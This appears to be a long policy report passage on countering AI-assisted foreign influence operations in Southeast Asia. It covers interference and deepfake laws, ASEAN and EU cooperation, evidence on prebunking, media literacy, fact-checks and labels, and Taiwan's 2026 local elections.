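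Australia's parliament passed two laws in 2018 after much public alarm. The first created crimes of foreign interference, with up to 20 years in prison for covert, deceptive or threatening conduct on behalf of a foreign principal. The first conviction came five years later, in December 2023, when a jury found Di Sanh Duong guilty. Duong, a Melbourne community leader, had tried to win influence with a federal minister through a hospital donation. He was sentenced to two years and nine months.

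The second law created a public register, the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme. People who lobby or campaign for a foreign government must register, and can go to prison for up to five years if they deliberately don't. A parliamentary committee concluded in March 2024 that the scheme had failed to achieve its purpose. Nobody had been prosecuted for failing to register. Openly foreign bodies had registered, but the register contained few of the Chinese links that had prompted it, since covert agents had no reason to sign up.

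Australia's abandoned misinformation bill used a different trigger: platforms would have had to manage content that was verifiably false or misleading and likely to cause serious harm, or face fines of up to 5 per cent of their global turnover. Professional news and satire were exempt, so a newspaper would have had more protection than a reader who repeated its story. Critics of the Philippine bill make a similar objection to its exemptions. The Australian bill's definition of disinformation also included inauthentic behaviour, which would have been easier to defend as a target on its own.

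Canada's Countering Foreign Interference Act, which became law in June 2024, made it a crime to use secret or deceptive means to influence a political process for a foreign entity, punishable by up to life in prison. It also created a registry. Anyone who makes an agreement with a foreign state to influence Canadian politics, including by posting on social media, must register it within 14 days. Breaches carry fines of up to C$5 million and up to five years in prison. The registry had not opened by the end of 2025, so the 2025 federal election took place without it.

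The Canadian registry would work well against the agency hired by the embassy, because the firm commits an offence by failing to declare its contract. Prosecutors would not need to prove that any post changed anyone's mind. A journalist or charity could stay within the law by declaring such an arrangement, but being publicly labelled a foreign agent can also do damage, as it has to independent groups in Russia and Georgia. The duty to declare is fairest when it covers work directed by a foreign state but not ordinary grants.

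### Election deepfake bans

South Korea has the strictest ban among these countries. Since January 2024, it has been illegal to campaign with realistic AI-made sound, images or video in the 90 days before an election, even if they are labeled. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, about $35,000. Outside that period, campaigners must label such material.

The National Election Commission acted on 388 posts during the April 2024 parliamentary election and more than 10,000 during the June 2025 presidential election. Most cases ended in removal rather than prosecution. The increase could reflect better tools and more monitoring as well as more fakes, and the figures do not show how many posts had a foreign origin. Many came from ordinary supporters making jokes or flattering pictures of candidates, and removing these posts limits free speech.

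Singapore's ban, passed in October 2024, is narrower. It covers realistic manipulated material that shows a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, and it applies from the formal start of the election until polls close. Platforms that ignore a removal order face fines of up to S$1 million, and individuals face up to a year in prison. The general election of May 2025 was its first test. The best-known orders in that campaign relied on an older rule against election advertising by foreigners. They blocked Facebook posts in which Malaysian politicians and a former Singaporean had tried to persuade voters openly, under their own names.

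Taiwan amended its election laws in 2023 so that candidates could ask the police to examine a suspected deepfake and then have platforms remove it. The Philippine election commission required candidates to disclose AI use in campaign material for the May 2025 election. The commission is now studying whether to make AI-made falsehoods about candidates an election offence that could lead to disqualification, according to Radyo Pilipinas. Brazil's electoral court adopted a similar sanction in 2024. Disqualification could deter a candidate's own staff but not a foreign operator, who might even post a fake in a candidate's favour to get that candidate disqualified.

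These rules usefully protect voters from a faked confession in the last week of a campaign, but none of them would apply to High Five's comments or the embassy agency's Taglish opinions.

### The record of laws against falsehood

Singapore's ministers have used the 2019 falsehoods law dozens of times. Most orders require a correction notice beside the original post, a milder remedy than the prison terms in House Bill 9465. But the first orders, in late 2019 and early 2020, went to opposition politicians, an opposition party and a critical website. When a post criticises a minister's policy, that minister often decides whether the post is false. Some supporters of the Philippine bill cite this law as a model, but Jonathan Corpus Ong, who studies the Philippine disinformation industry, told Cepeda that the comparison does not hold.

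Malaysia's parliament passed an Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, weeks before a general election. Police soon investigated the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, for saying that someone had sabotaged his plane. The first person convicted was a Danish visitor who had complained in a video that the police were slow. Mahathir won the election, and his government repealed the Act the following year.

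Indonesia may adopt a law that targets both falsehoods and foreign influence. In January 2026 the government confirmed that it was preparing a bill against disinformation and foreign propaganda. Journalists' and rights groups objected that the country already punishes false news under its electronic information law. President Prabowo Subianto had earlier accused foreign powers of paying non-governmental organisations to divide Indonesians, so these groups have good reason to worry about who would count as a propagandist. A law limited to secret work for foreign states would be harder to use against them. But it would not cover the Rohingya rumours of 2023, because the buzzers who spread them were working for Indonesians or for nobody.

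### Proving the foreign link when AI does the writing

Local contractors make these laws easier to enforce. A court in Manila can order a search of a marketing firm in Makati, question its accountant and fine its directors, but it has no such power over an office in Fujian. AI makes enforcement harder because it reduces the number of witnesses. InfinitUs needed a team of 11, and two former employees later talked to reporters. An agency with a model and two trusted staff might leave no witnesses. If it ran the model on its own computers, no AI company would have a record of the prompts either.

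The remaining evidence is the contract, the payments and who controls the accounts. A useful Philippine law would therefore need ways to obtain that evidence more than it needs longer prison sentences. It could criminalise secretly running fake accounts under a foreign state's direction, require firms to register paid political work for foreign governments, and let a judge open bank records and order platforms to hand over login data. It should apply to any foreign government, including an ally whose embassy pays influencers without disclosing it.

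Such an offence would still not reach an operator who works from abroad with no local help. A platform can remove the operator's accounts under its own rules, and a government can block a website, but there is nobody in the country to put on trial. The offence would also not cover domestic troll farms, which account for much of the fake activity Filipinos see. Disclosure rules for paid political content, like those in House Bill 9465, could deal with some of these farms without requiring a court to decide what is true.

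## What can neighbouring states do together?

Influence operators reuse accounts, images and suppliers in several countries, so one government's evidence can help another. The Nine-emdash Line network targeted Vietnam as well as the Philippines. The scam centre that used ChatGPT against Indonesian men was very likely in Cambodia, where Indonesian police have no authority.

The obvious forum is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose 11 members decide by consensus. It has written voluntary guidance on false content but has done very little about covert campaigns by foreign states. A few willing states could go further without waiting for the rest. Europe's experience suggests they would need analysts and a common way of recording evidence more than a treaty.

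### What states could share

| What they share | Trust needed | Law needed |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators: account names, web domains, hashtags, images and videos | Recipients will not use the list against their critics | Compliance with privacy law, because some accounts belong to real people |
| Analysts | The host lets foreigners see its working files | A secondment agreement and security vetting |
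| Language data: labelled posts and tests | Very little | Permission to reuse the posts, with names removed |
| Joint attribution | Partners accept each other's evidence, some of it secret, and the risk of retaliation | None for a public statement; sanctions need national laws |
| Joint bargaining with platforms | No member settles alone for better terms | Similar duties in each member's law |

Indicators are the most useful of these day to day. A government can turn an image into a short code, called a perceptual hash, that barely changes when someone crops or compresses the image. Partners can then use the code to search for copies, such as the Nine-emdash pictures of President Marcos that a second Chinese cluster reused in 2026.

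Sharing evidence can also spread errors. If Manila sent Jakarta an unchecked list like the one in the earlier worked example, where about seven in ten flagged accounts belonged to genuine users, Indonesian officials might treat thousands of innocent people as proven foreign agents. A shared list should therefore contain only accounts that a person has checked, each with a confidence level and an expiry date.

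Neighbouring states can most easily start by sharing language data. Malaysia, Singapore and Brunei all use Malay, which is close to Indonesian, and they could share a labelled set of Malay political comments without revealing state secrets. SEA-LION already shows that states in the region will use a common language model.

Joint attribution is the most demanding form of cooperation for governments, but it doesn't require a common legal system. In June 2025, France's agency VIGINUM, the British foreign ministry and the EU's diplomatic service published a joint technical report on African Initiative, a Russian outlet that the report linked to covert operations (cited in Hanhijärvi). Britain took part even though it had left the EU five years earlier.

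Southeast Asian states would have more influence over platforms if they bargained jointly. *Tackling the Disinformation Ecosystem* recommends that ASEAN use its market size to press for more openness about algorithms and moderation. About 437 million people in the region, or 64 per cent of its population of 680 million, are active on social media. At the revenue per user assumed earlier for the Philippines, they would bring Meta at most about $10 billion a year, or 5 per cent of its revenue. That is about five times what the Philippines can threaten to withhold alone, but still much less than Europe's share, which is more than a fifth.

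### What ASEAN has agreed

The Philippines put fake news on ASEAN's agenda as chair in 2017, according to ERIA's *Combatting Fake News the ASEAN Way*. ASEAN's information ministers adopted a declaration the next year. In September 2023 they endorsed a guideline that Indonesia had initiated, The Malaysian Insight reports.

ASEAN's *Guideline on Management of Government Information in Combating Fake News and Disinformation* (2023) is mainly a handbook for government information officers. It covers checking sources, answering false reports and running counter-campaigns. Its advice is not binding, although ministers endorsed it and it is called a "legal document" in the foreword.

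Its definition of disinformation fits covert foreign campaigns poorly. The criteria include spreading untrue information to interfere in a country's domestic politics and intending to undermine the country's stability. Neither requires a foreign sponsor, so an opposition party's false leaflet could qualify. A foreign state's fake accounts would fall outside the definition if they posted only opinions or genuine news articles.

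ASEAN has also published two voluntary guides on AI governance, a general one in 2024 and one on generative AI in 2025. They advise organisations that build or use AI, and the second lists deepfakes and disinformation among the risks. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes ASEAN's instruments on AI, cybercrime and online harm as "soft law" that needs adapting to AI agents. Adapting them would help companies that intend to comply but would not affect troll farms.

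The ASEAN defence ministers' Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence, which opened in Singapore in 2023, comes closest to a body for sharing threat information. It runs a Malware Information Sharing Platform, where defence ministries can exchange details of hostile software, and co-organises a yearly symposium. *Enhancing ASEAN Cooperation Against AI-Powered Cyber Influence Operations* (2024), from the Singapore graduate school RSIS, urges defence ministries to make fuller use of the platform and the symposium against AI-assisted influence operations, while acknowledging that they guard threat information closely. The proposal is practical because the widely used open-source program that shares the platform's name already has categories for describing influence operations.

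The Philippines brought malign interference into ASEAN's official discussions in 2025 by raising it at the ASEAN Maritime Security Dialogue. Nguyen reports in *Malign Interference Operations Enter ASEAN's Official Dialogue Agenda* that Manila has also called for an ASEAN intergovernmental body to resist China's maritime claims and disinformation campaigns. Including the maritime claims made the proposal much harder to accept for members that have no maritime dispute with China.

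The clearest commitment on foreign manipulation comes from a meeting between ASEAN and the EU. After talks in Brunei in April, their foreign ministers said in a joint statement that they "remained committed to cooperate" on foreign information manipulation and interference (ASEAN, 2026). The statement lists the subject alongside maritime security, cyber security, counter-terrorism and space. It also names five EU-funded security projects but does not assign the subject to any of them.

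| Instrument | Binding? | What it has produced | Does it cover foreign states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline on fake news, 2023 | No | A handbook with a case study from each of the ten members at the time | Only as possible sources of false content |
| AI governance guides, 2024 and 2025 | No | Advice for organisations that build or use AI | No |
| Defence ministers' centre in Singapore | No | A malware-sharing platform, a symposium and reports | Potentially, as its remit includes disinformation |
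| Maritime Security Dialogue, 2025 | No | A discussion | Yes, because the Philippines raised China's conduct |
| Joint statement with the EU, April 2026 | No | A promise to cooperate | Yes, without naming any |

Responsibility for countering an influence operation that uses AI is also split among three groups of ASEAN officials. Information ministers, who handle fake news, belong to the socio-cultural branch. The working group on AI governance belongs to the economic branch, and the defence ministers belong to the political-security branch. RSIS's *AI in Defence* (2025) suggests exchanges between the defence officials and the AI working group. The information ministers' staff should take part too, since they have worked on fake news the longest.

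The Philippines chaired ASEAN again in 2026 and had a chance to push the matter further. The list of key deliverables in the May summit's statement from Cebu covers AI for small businesses, family policy, ageing and disaster response, but does not mention disinformation (ASEAN, 2026). *2026 ASEAN Summit in PH* (Galaura, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry's spokesman expected the November summit to discuss food security, crime and online scams, and migrant workers.

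### Why members cannot agree

ASEAN works by consensus, so any one member can block a joint statement. In 2012 its foreign ministers ended their annual meeting without a joint communiqué for the first time, because Cambodia, then the chair, would not accept wording on the South China Sea. A statement blaming China for fake accounts would probably meet similar resistance.

The members see China very differently. Nguyen cites polling by the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian research firm, in which the share of Malaysians with a positive view of China rose from 39 per cent in 2022 to 77 per cent in 2024. Nguyen links the rise partly to China's support for the Palestinians during the war in Gaza and partly to Chinese narratives aimed at ethnic Chinese Malaysians, but the polling does not show how much each contributed. Malaysia's government has its own reasons for caution. It was the first in the region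 to open diplomatic relations with Beijing, in 1974, and a commentator quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions* (2025) contrasts its good relations with China to the position of the Philippines, an American ally.

Trade and investment also matter. China has been the region's largest trading partner since 2009. Its direct investment there has grown from $1.2 billion to $25.4 billion over two decades, according to *Opening Remarks*, a speech by ASEAN's secretary-general (Kao, 2026).

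Some members also run or tolerate operations of their own. *Fake news and disinformation in Southeast Asia* (Putra, 2024) cites accounts of Myanmar's authorities spreading false stories to deepen ethnic divisions, and Myanmar contributed a case study to the ASEAN guideline. Members also target one another. Fulcrum's *Agentic AI on Social Media Platforms in Southeast Asia* mentions "cyber war" during the border conflicts between Thailand and Cambodia. If all 11 governments shared a list of suspicious accounts, some would have an interest in adding dissidents to it. *Tackling the Disinformation Ecosystem* describes a survey in which nearly 90 of 100 specialists on the region were wary of government-led regulation.

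ASEAN's principle of non-interference is a weaker obstacle to joint action than it looks. It discourages members from criticising each other's conduct at home, but the 1976 Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, which contains it, also binds outside powers that have joined, including China since 2003 and the United States since 2009. Paying a Manila firm to run fake Filipino accounts is hard to reconcile with that commitment, as was the Pentagon's vaccine campaign. A formal case is unlikely because the treaty's dispute council has never been used and needs the consent of the parties to a dispute. A government could still cite the treaty in a complaint without asking its neighbours to take sides over the South China Sea.

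Putra proposes that ASEAN start with subjects on which members already agree, such as terrorism and Covid-19 hoaxes, and create a fact-checking network. Each government would keep its own methods, including censorship and firewalls. The plan could probably win consensus, but it has serious drawbacks. It would put ASEAN's name on work that some members would use to control their own press, and it would postpone action against external disinformation, which Putra identifies as the main difficulty.

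Cooperation on online scams shows that ASEAN members can work together when no government defends the culprits. *ASEAN, dialogue partners tackle solutions to rampant online scams* (Nuval, 2026) describes scams as a common adversary for ASEAN and its partners. The members have already adopted a declaration on cybercrime and scams and a guide to anti-scam policy. This work may also be their best indirect way to cooperate against influence operations. Scammers and hired propagandists both need SIM cards, fake accounts and people willing to lend their bank accounts, so a channel for tracing these across borders could help against both without a debate about China.

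### The AI centres with China

While ASEAN was making little progress on interference, it was building closer ties with China on AI. Two centres with similar names have opened. Xinhua's *China-ASEAN AI application center construction officially launched* (2025) reports that China's economic planning agency and the regional government launched the one in Nanning, in southern China, in September 2025. By that December it had signed up 61 Chinese AI projects and 14 ASEAN companies, according to Xinhua's *活力中国调研行丨走进中国—东盟国家人工智能应用合作中心* (2026).

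The second, the China-ASEAN AI Industry Innovation Center, opened in Beijing on 24 May 2026 with support from China's industry ministry. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists four priorities in *New China-ASEAN AI Cooperation Mechanism Launched in Beijing*: joint research, trade and investment, common standards and governance rules, and training and infrastructure.

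Its sponsors justify it mainly on economic grounds. At the opening, Kao cited an estimate that AI could add 10 to 18 per cent to ASEAN's output by 2030. He wanted cheap language models adapted to the region, and AI training for officials, company staff and students. Poorer members have few other offers of this kind. Kao also said that ASEAN should "move beyond the issue of AI governance principles" and focus on deployment.

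*The ASEAN-China AI Center* (2026), a column in The Diplomat's ASEAN Beat, argues that joint research and shared data could speed the spread of Chinese agent software before the region has rules for it, and so make influence campaigns easier. It cites AI-made Chinese-language videos attacking Singapore's leaders, but says they are unconnected to the centre.

This is the weaker part of the critics' case, because Chinese operators already have DeepSeek and Qwen and do not need a training centre in Beijing to reach Filipinos. The stronger worry is about the rules. ASEAN planned to set up its own AI Safety Network in late 2026, and Kao told the Beijing audience that this network would support a governance framework reflecting "shared consensus between ASEAN and China". If the network adopts that aim, it will be an awkward place to discuss Chinese influence operations.

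Dependence on China or the United States is a further concern. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that ASEAN countries could come to rely too heavily on Chinese technology, and that the United States could use economic pressure to stop them from buying it. Lee, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, argues that developing countries find Chinese offers hard to resist even when American technology is better. Google, which competes with Chinese AI companies, sponsored Lee's research.

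China also takes part in the region's talks about disinformation. On 9 June 2026, more than 150 delegates from China and Southeast Asia met at a media forum in Shenyang and called for solidarity against it, according to The Manila Times' *Asean-China forum fights disinformation* (2026). Beijing can easily endorse a campaign that targets false news but ignores hidden sponsors. This is another reason for ASEAN texts to define the problem by whether the sponsor is hidden.

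### Links outside ASEAN

The Philippines' strongest security ties in the region are with Japan and Australia, and they mostly concern ships, troops and cyber security. A 2024 memorandum with Australia covers cyber and critical technology. The Philippines has no publicly known channel with either country for exchanging lists of fake accounts. Both would be sensible first partners for such a channel, because they face Chinese influence campaigns themselves and have more analysts than the Philippines.

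In June 2025 the EU and the Philippines agreed to start a security and defence dialogue that includes foreign information manipulation. The EU also funds Philstar's project on information disorder, which has produced more public work than the dialogue. Such a project is easier to start than an intelligence partnership because reporters work from public posts and publish what they find. Such grants would be safer if several donors shared the cost.

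Taiwan has the most relevant experience, but the Philippines does not recognise it as a state. Manila loosened its limits on official travel to Taiwan in April 2025, mainly for trade and investment. Researchers face fewer restrictions. Taiwan's Doublethink Lab already works with partners abroad on an index of Chinese influence, and it could compare data with PCIJ or a Philippine university without a government agreement.

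The G7 set up its Rapid Response Mechanism in 2018 to share information on foreign threats to democracy. Canada and Japan are members, Canada's foreign ministry coordinates it, and Australia takes part as an observer, but no Southeast Asian state has joined. Making the Philippines an observer would require little of the members and would partly replace what Manila lost when the US State Department closed its counter-interference office.

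### How well Europe's arrangements work

The EU's Rapid Alert System, which began in March 2019, connects a contact point in each member state with the EU's institutions. Members can post analyses, compare what they have seen and warn each other of a campaign. When the EU's auditors reported in 2021, the system had helped members share information but had never issued an alert, and a few countries accounted for much of the activity. Governments had not agreed on what was serious enough to justify an alert, and many had little to share.

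The shared reporting standard addresses part of that problem. The EU's diplomatic service set it out in 2023 by combining two free tools. STIX is a format that cyber security teams use to exchange data between computers, and DISARM is a public list of manipulation techniques, each with its own code. An analyst records an incident's channels, posts, technique codes, target and any attribution. Another country's software can then read the record and compare it with that country's own records.

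Using the standard, the service's March 2025 report described 505 incidents involving about 38,000 channels. It sorted the channels by their relationship to a state, from official accounts to those that only behave in line with that state. This distinction would improve maps like the one of Chinese influence in Malaysia, which grouped embassies with fake accounts. The incident count reflects what analysts chose to examine, so it cannot show whether manipulation is growing or whether the standard has reduced it.

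The Hybrid Centre of Excellence in Helsinki offers expertise, training and contacts to 35 states, the EU and NATO, but it cannot order anyone to act. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving. Hanhijärvi's paper, which the centre published, is typical of its work. It draws on a workshop of experts to compare Chinese and Russian uses of AI. Such work probably helps the officials who take part do their jobs better, but nobody has measured its effect on influence operations.

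The European Democracy Shield, which the European Commission announced in November 2025, is too recent to judge. It includes a network of fact-checkers, support for independent media, and a new centre for democratic resilience that member states can choose to join.

Europe's sharing has had some visible results. In July 2023 the EU imposed sanctions on seven people and five organisations over a Russian campaign that copied the websites of European newspapers. Researchers and VIGINUM had already exposed the campaign. It continued anyway, using new web addresses. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the EU sent specialists to help the government, although Moldova is not a member.

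A joint label can also damage trust. In early 2018 an EU team that collected examples of pro-Kremlin disinformation listed articles by three Dutch outlets. The outlets went to court, the team withdrew the entries, and the Dutch parliament called for the project to close. The team had relied on judgements about content, and ASEAN's guideline does the same.

To explain the difference between Europe and Southeast Asia, Putra points to Europe's shared view of the threat, which led the EU to create its first team against Russian disinformation in 2015. The EU also has money, permanent staff and, in the Digital Services Act, a law that lets it fine platforms. The need for unanimity does not explain the difference, because EU sanctions require it too.

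### What a small group could copy

The reporting standard is the first thing to copy, because both of its tools are free and it requires no treaty. Philippine, Japanese and Australian analysts could record the same past case, such as the Nine-Dash Line, and compare their entries. This would quickly show where they disagree about evidence, before they have to decide during a live campaign.

Neighbouring states could also set up a small centre on the Helsinki model, starting with a few seconded analysts at a university and a published budget. The Singapore defence centre has the premises and the software, but it reports to all of ASEAN's defence ministers, so it is better suited to training than to naming the states behind influence operations.

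An alert channel should come with a rule for using it. Partners could agree to warn one another within a day when they find the same accounts or web domains in two countries, or when an operation reaches Category Four on the Breakout Scale, meaning mainstream media have picked it up. Each alert would go to a named official who must reply. Without such a rule, partners would probably stop using the channel, as happened with Europe's.

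The group could agree on one sentence for each member to put in its own law, such as a requirement that large platforms publicly report the influence operations they remove, country by country. It could not copy the EU's fines or common sanctions.

Choosing the group's members is difficult. The Philippines, Japan and Australia trust one another largely because all three are American allies, and they might keep quiet about a campaign like the one the US military ran in 2020. Indonesia or Malaysia would have less reason to protect Washington but more reason to avoid offending Beijing. Including one of them would make the group slower to agree, but its findings would be more credible to Southeast Asians who suspect that talk of foreign interference is a way to attack China.

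## Which defences have been shown to work?

Nobody has yet shown that a national defence against influence operations changed the result of an election. The evidence for particular measures is better. Platforms can remove fake accounts once someone points them out, and a school course that runs for several months can make teenagers better at telling true news from false. Short games, tips and warnings have small effects that often fade within weeks, and in several Indian trials they had no effect.

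Nearly all the trials test whether people believe false statements, but hired accounts like those of InfinitUs mostly post opinions. Hardly any experiment has tested what protects readers from many fake accounts that pose as neighbours and all express dislike of the same politician.

### Why success is hard to measure

When an election passes quietly, the defence may have been good, the attack may have been weak, or the attack may have gone unnoticed. Before Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024, fact-checkers and officials prepared for many deepfakes and then saw few. Their preparations may have deterred some operators. But a search for fake videos would miss operations that distort how common an opinion seems, which Taiwanese defenders told Daepp and colleagues they worried about.

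Counts of removed accounts are the easiest results to collect but the weakest evidence that a defence worked, since a platform can delete thousands of accounts that nobody followed. View counts show that posts appeared on screens, but one person can view a post many times and operators can buy views. Changes in opinions or votes matter most but are the hardest to establish, because researchers have to compare people who saw the campaign with similar people who did not.

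That comparison takes a very large number of people. To detect a difference of d in the share of people who hold an opinion, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who hold the opinion to begin with, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that limit false alarms to 5 per cent and missed effects to 20 per cent. If half of voters support a candidate and a campaign costs her one percentage point, researchers need about 39,200 people in each group. An ordinary poll interviews about 1,000. An operation could therefore decide a close election without showing up in any survey, and so could a good defence.

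### Prebunking games and briefings

Prebunking warns people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses results from prebunking videos that Roozenbeek and colleagues tested on YouTube. The most effective video, about false either-or choices, had an effect size of 0.13 (Cohen's h), which would raise the share of viewers answering a question correctly from 50 per cent to about 56 or 57 per cent. The paper applies this effect to a model of Twitter, generously assuming that it would carry over from YouTube and last a month. The simulated users remained as divided into separate camps as before.

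Indonesian results are more encouraging. In *Playing Gali Fakta inoculates Indonesian participants against false information*, people who played a game designed for Indonesians became more sceptical of false headlines and less willing to share them, without becoming more suspicious of true ones. *Examining the Impacts of a Gamified Media Literacy Intervention in Indonesia* describes a game that imitates WhatsApp chats with relatives. Players reported more motivation to spot and oppose false information, and still did two weeks later. This evidence is weaker because people can be motivated to spot false information without being better at it, and because the study compared players' answers before and after the game.

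*Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India* found that a similar game had no significant effect on how reliable players in north India thought false messages were. The game's method had repeatedly worked in Western samples, so a ministry in Manila or Jakarta should test an imported game on its own public before paying to spread it.

*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) tested articles, some written entirely by AI, that prepared US voters for false rumours about the 2024 election. Readers believed the rumours less and trusted national elections more. About two weeks later, the effect on the rumours remained but the gain in trust had disappeared. Such a brief gain in trust is a poor result for a country like Taiwan, where officials think the main aim of Chinese campaigns is to make people distrust elections.

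In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to teach people the persuasion strategies that false claims share, such as appeals to authority or fear. They sorted 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages by strategy. American volunteers then read a briefing on the strategies, practised on three claims and rated twenty more. On average they became slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, but the gain could have been due to chance. On unfamiliar claims, the briefing widened the gap between their ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 0.80. A foreign operation's new rumour would usually be unfamiliar, so this approach deserves a trial in Tagalog or Indonesian.

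### Media-literacy teaching

Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* tested an hour of in-person training during India's 2019 election. The training showed people how to use a fact-checking site and search for the origin of an image, but it did not improve their ability to identify false news. According to *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), written tips helped Americans and an online sample of Indians, but the gain among the Indians had disappeared several weeks later. The tips had no effect in a largely rural part of north India.

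Personalised feedback seems to help people identify fake news. *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021), a randomised trial in Pakistan, found that a general educational video had no effect on its own. Adding feedback on how each person had responded to fake news in the past improved identification by 0.14 standard deviations, a small gain.

The largest gain came from a course with much more teaching in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) worked with a state agency to give students aged 13 to 18 four 90-minute classes on misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Students in the comparison villages took English conversation classes, so both groups got the same attention. Students who took the misinformation course were better at judging news by 0.32 standard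 deviations, which puts the average one ahead of about 63 per cent of the comparison group.

Most of the gain remained four months later. The students were also better at judging political news, although the course had covered only health, and their parents had improved too. But the course did not make students as a whole more likely to act against misinformation. Only one in ten students owned a mobile phone, so the trial is weak evidence of how they would behave on TikTok.

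| Measure and place | People | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour class, India | 1,224 | No gain | None to measure |
| Prebunking game, north India | 757 | No gain | None to measure |
| Four classes over 14 weeks, Bihar | About 13,500 | 0.32 standard deviations better | 0.26 after four months, in a sample of 2,059 |
| WhatsApp-style game, Indonesia | 504 | More motivation to spot false information | Held for two weeks |
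| Articles on election rumours, United States | 4,293 | Less belief in rumours, more trust in elections | After two weeks, only the effect on rumours remained |
| Briefing on persuasion strategies, United States | 749, in five groups | No significant average gain | Not reported |

A small Indonesian pilot also had promising results. In *Pilot Study Suggests Online Media Literacy Programming Reduces Belief in False News* (2021), 58.3 per cent of people who used a teaching website identified false headlines, compared with 42.4 per cent of a control group. But people who work through such a website may be more motivated than average, and the researchers had not yet tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

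A long course cannot help much against a campaign that starts six weeks before a vote. It is meant to help in later elections, and a government has to keep paying for it when no crisis is in sight. In Ukraine, adults who had taken a programme called Learn to Discern were still 13 per cent more likely to identify a fake news story 18 months later, which is some evidence that the effect lasts.

### Fact-checks, AI labels and naming the sponsor

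Fact-checks reliably reduce belief in the claim they address. Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain in 2020 and found that they lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites research in which the effects of fact-checks of Covid-19 claims in the United States, Britain and Canada faded sooner, disappearing within weeks.

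Warning labels on posts also work, at least among Americans. In experiments with more than 14,000 people, Martel and Rand found that fact-checkers' warning labels cut belief in false headlines by about 28 per cent and willingness to share them by about 25 per cent. Labels cost little, but they can appear only after someone has checked the claim, and they don't apply to opinions.

Who delivers a correction may matter as much as its content. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) reviews field trials in places with low literacy and finds that most one-off efforts had disappointing results. One exception was a series of corrections that a trusted civil-society group sent over WhatsApp, which raised knowledge and changed behaviour. AI can deliver corrections too. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports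 that talking to a model reduced people's belief in false claims but did not teach them to spot new ones on their own.

Labelling content as AI-generated is a much weaker defence. Altay and Gilardi tested such labels on headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The labels made readers trust and share both true and false headlines less, but the effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Most of those who saw an AI label believed it, but the arguments persuaded them about as much as they persuaded everyone else. An AI label is therefore unlikely to make an influence operation's comments much less persuasive, even if a platform manages to attach one.

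There is less evidence on whether naming the foreign sponsor works. Carter and Carter showed Americans material from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and support for a smaller American role in the world rose by 10 to 20 points. Support rose even when they told people that the Russian government paid for RT. Nassetta and Gross found that labelling state-funded YouTube channels could weaken such an effect, but only if viewers noticed the label.

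Both studies concerned a broadcaster that does not hide its owner. People who learn that a seemingly local channel, such as Ni Hao Manila, belongs to an embassy's contractor may feel deceived and react more strongly. Until someone tests this, the best arguments for public attribution are that it prompts platforms to remove accounts, as Meta did when Reuters asked about the ten InfinitUs accounts, and that it gives voters information they are entitled to have.

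### Do warnings make people doubt true news?

Critics of these campaigns argue that constantly hearing about disinformation makes people distrust everything, and the evidence partly supports them. In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation. These measures lowered belief in both false and true claims. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that warning Americans about deepfakes did not help them spot fakes but made them disbelieve real videos.

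Even a small loss of trust in true news can outweigh the benefit of a warning about false news, because most news is true. Suppose someone reads 95 true stories and five false ones. A warning cuts the chance of believing each false story from 40 to 30 per cent, and the chance of believing each true one from 70 to 68 per cent. On average, the reader believes 0.5 fewer false stories and 1.9 fewer true ones. The figures are invented, but they show why trials should always measure belief in true news too.

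Guo and colleagues did measure belief in true claims, and the average rating was practically identical in all five of their groups. Their briefing included a reminder that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false, and a separate test on language models suggests that such a reminder can matter. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received only the list of strategies, it rated true claims lower. With the reminder added, it rated them higher and false ones lower. These findings and the result of the Indonesian game suggest that a well-designed warning need not make people cynical. But these were single sessions, so we can't tell from them how years of official announcements affect a public.

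### Taiwan, November 2026

Taiwan's National Security Bureau warned lawmakers in October 2026 that China had spread more than 2.5 million disputed or false items online in the first nine months of the year, 48 per cent more than a year earlier. *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (Lee, 2026) reports that the items concerned energy, food security, defence and the images of particular candidates. State media often launched a story, and fake accounts and public relations firms then spread it. The bureau also accused China of using AI to study candidates and polls. Beijing has previously denied interfering. The rise could reflect more propaganda, better searching or a broader definition of "disputed", and the total does not show how many people saw the items.

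Taiwanese officials sent Meta a list of nearly 2,700 accounts in the weeks before the vote on 28 November. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) gives details from internal government reports. About 2,400 of the accounts were on Threads, Meta's text-based platform. They fell into 27 groups of accounts with similar Chinese names and different numbers, and 74 per cent listed China as their location. About 260 others had posted more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, which drew 2.35 million interactions. Some videos accused Puma Shen, the ruling party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, of having been a school bully, which Shen denies.

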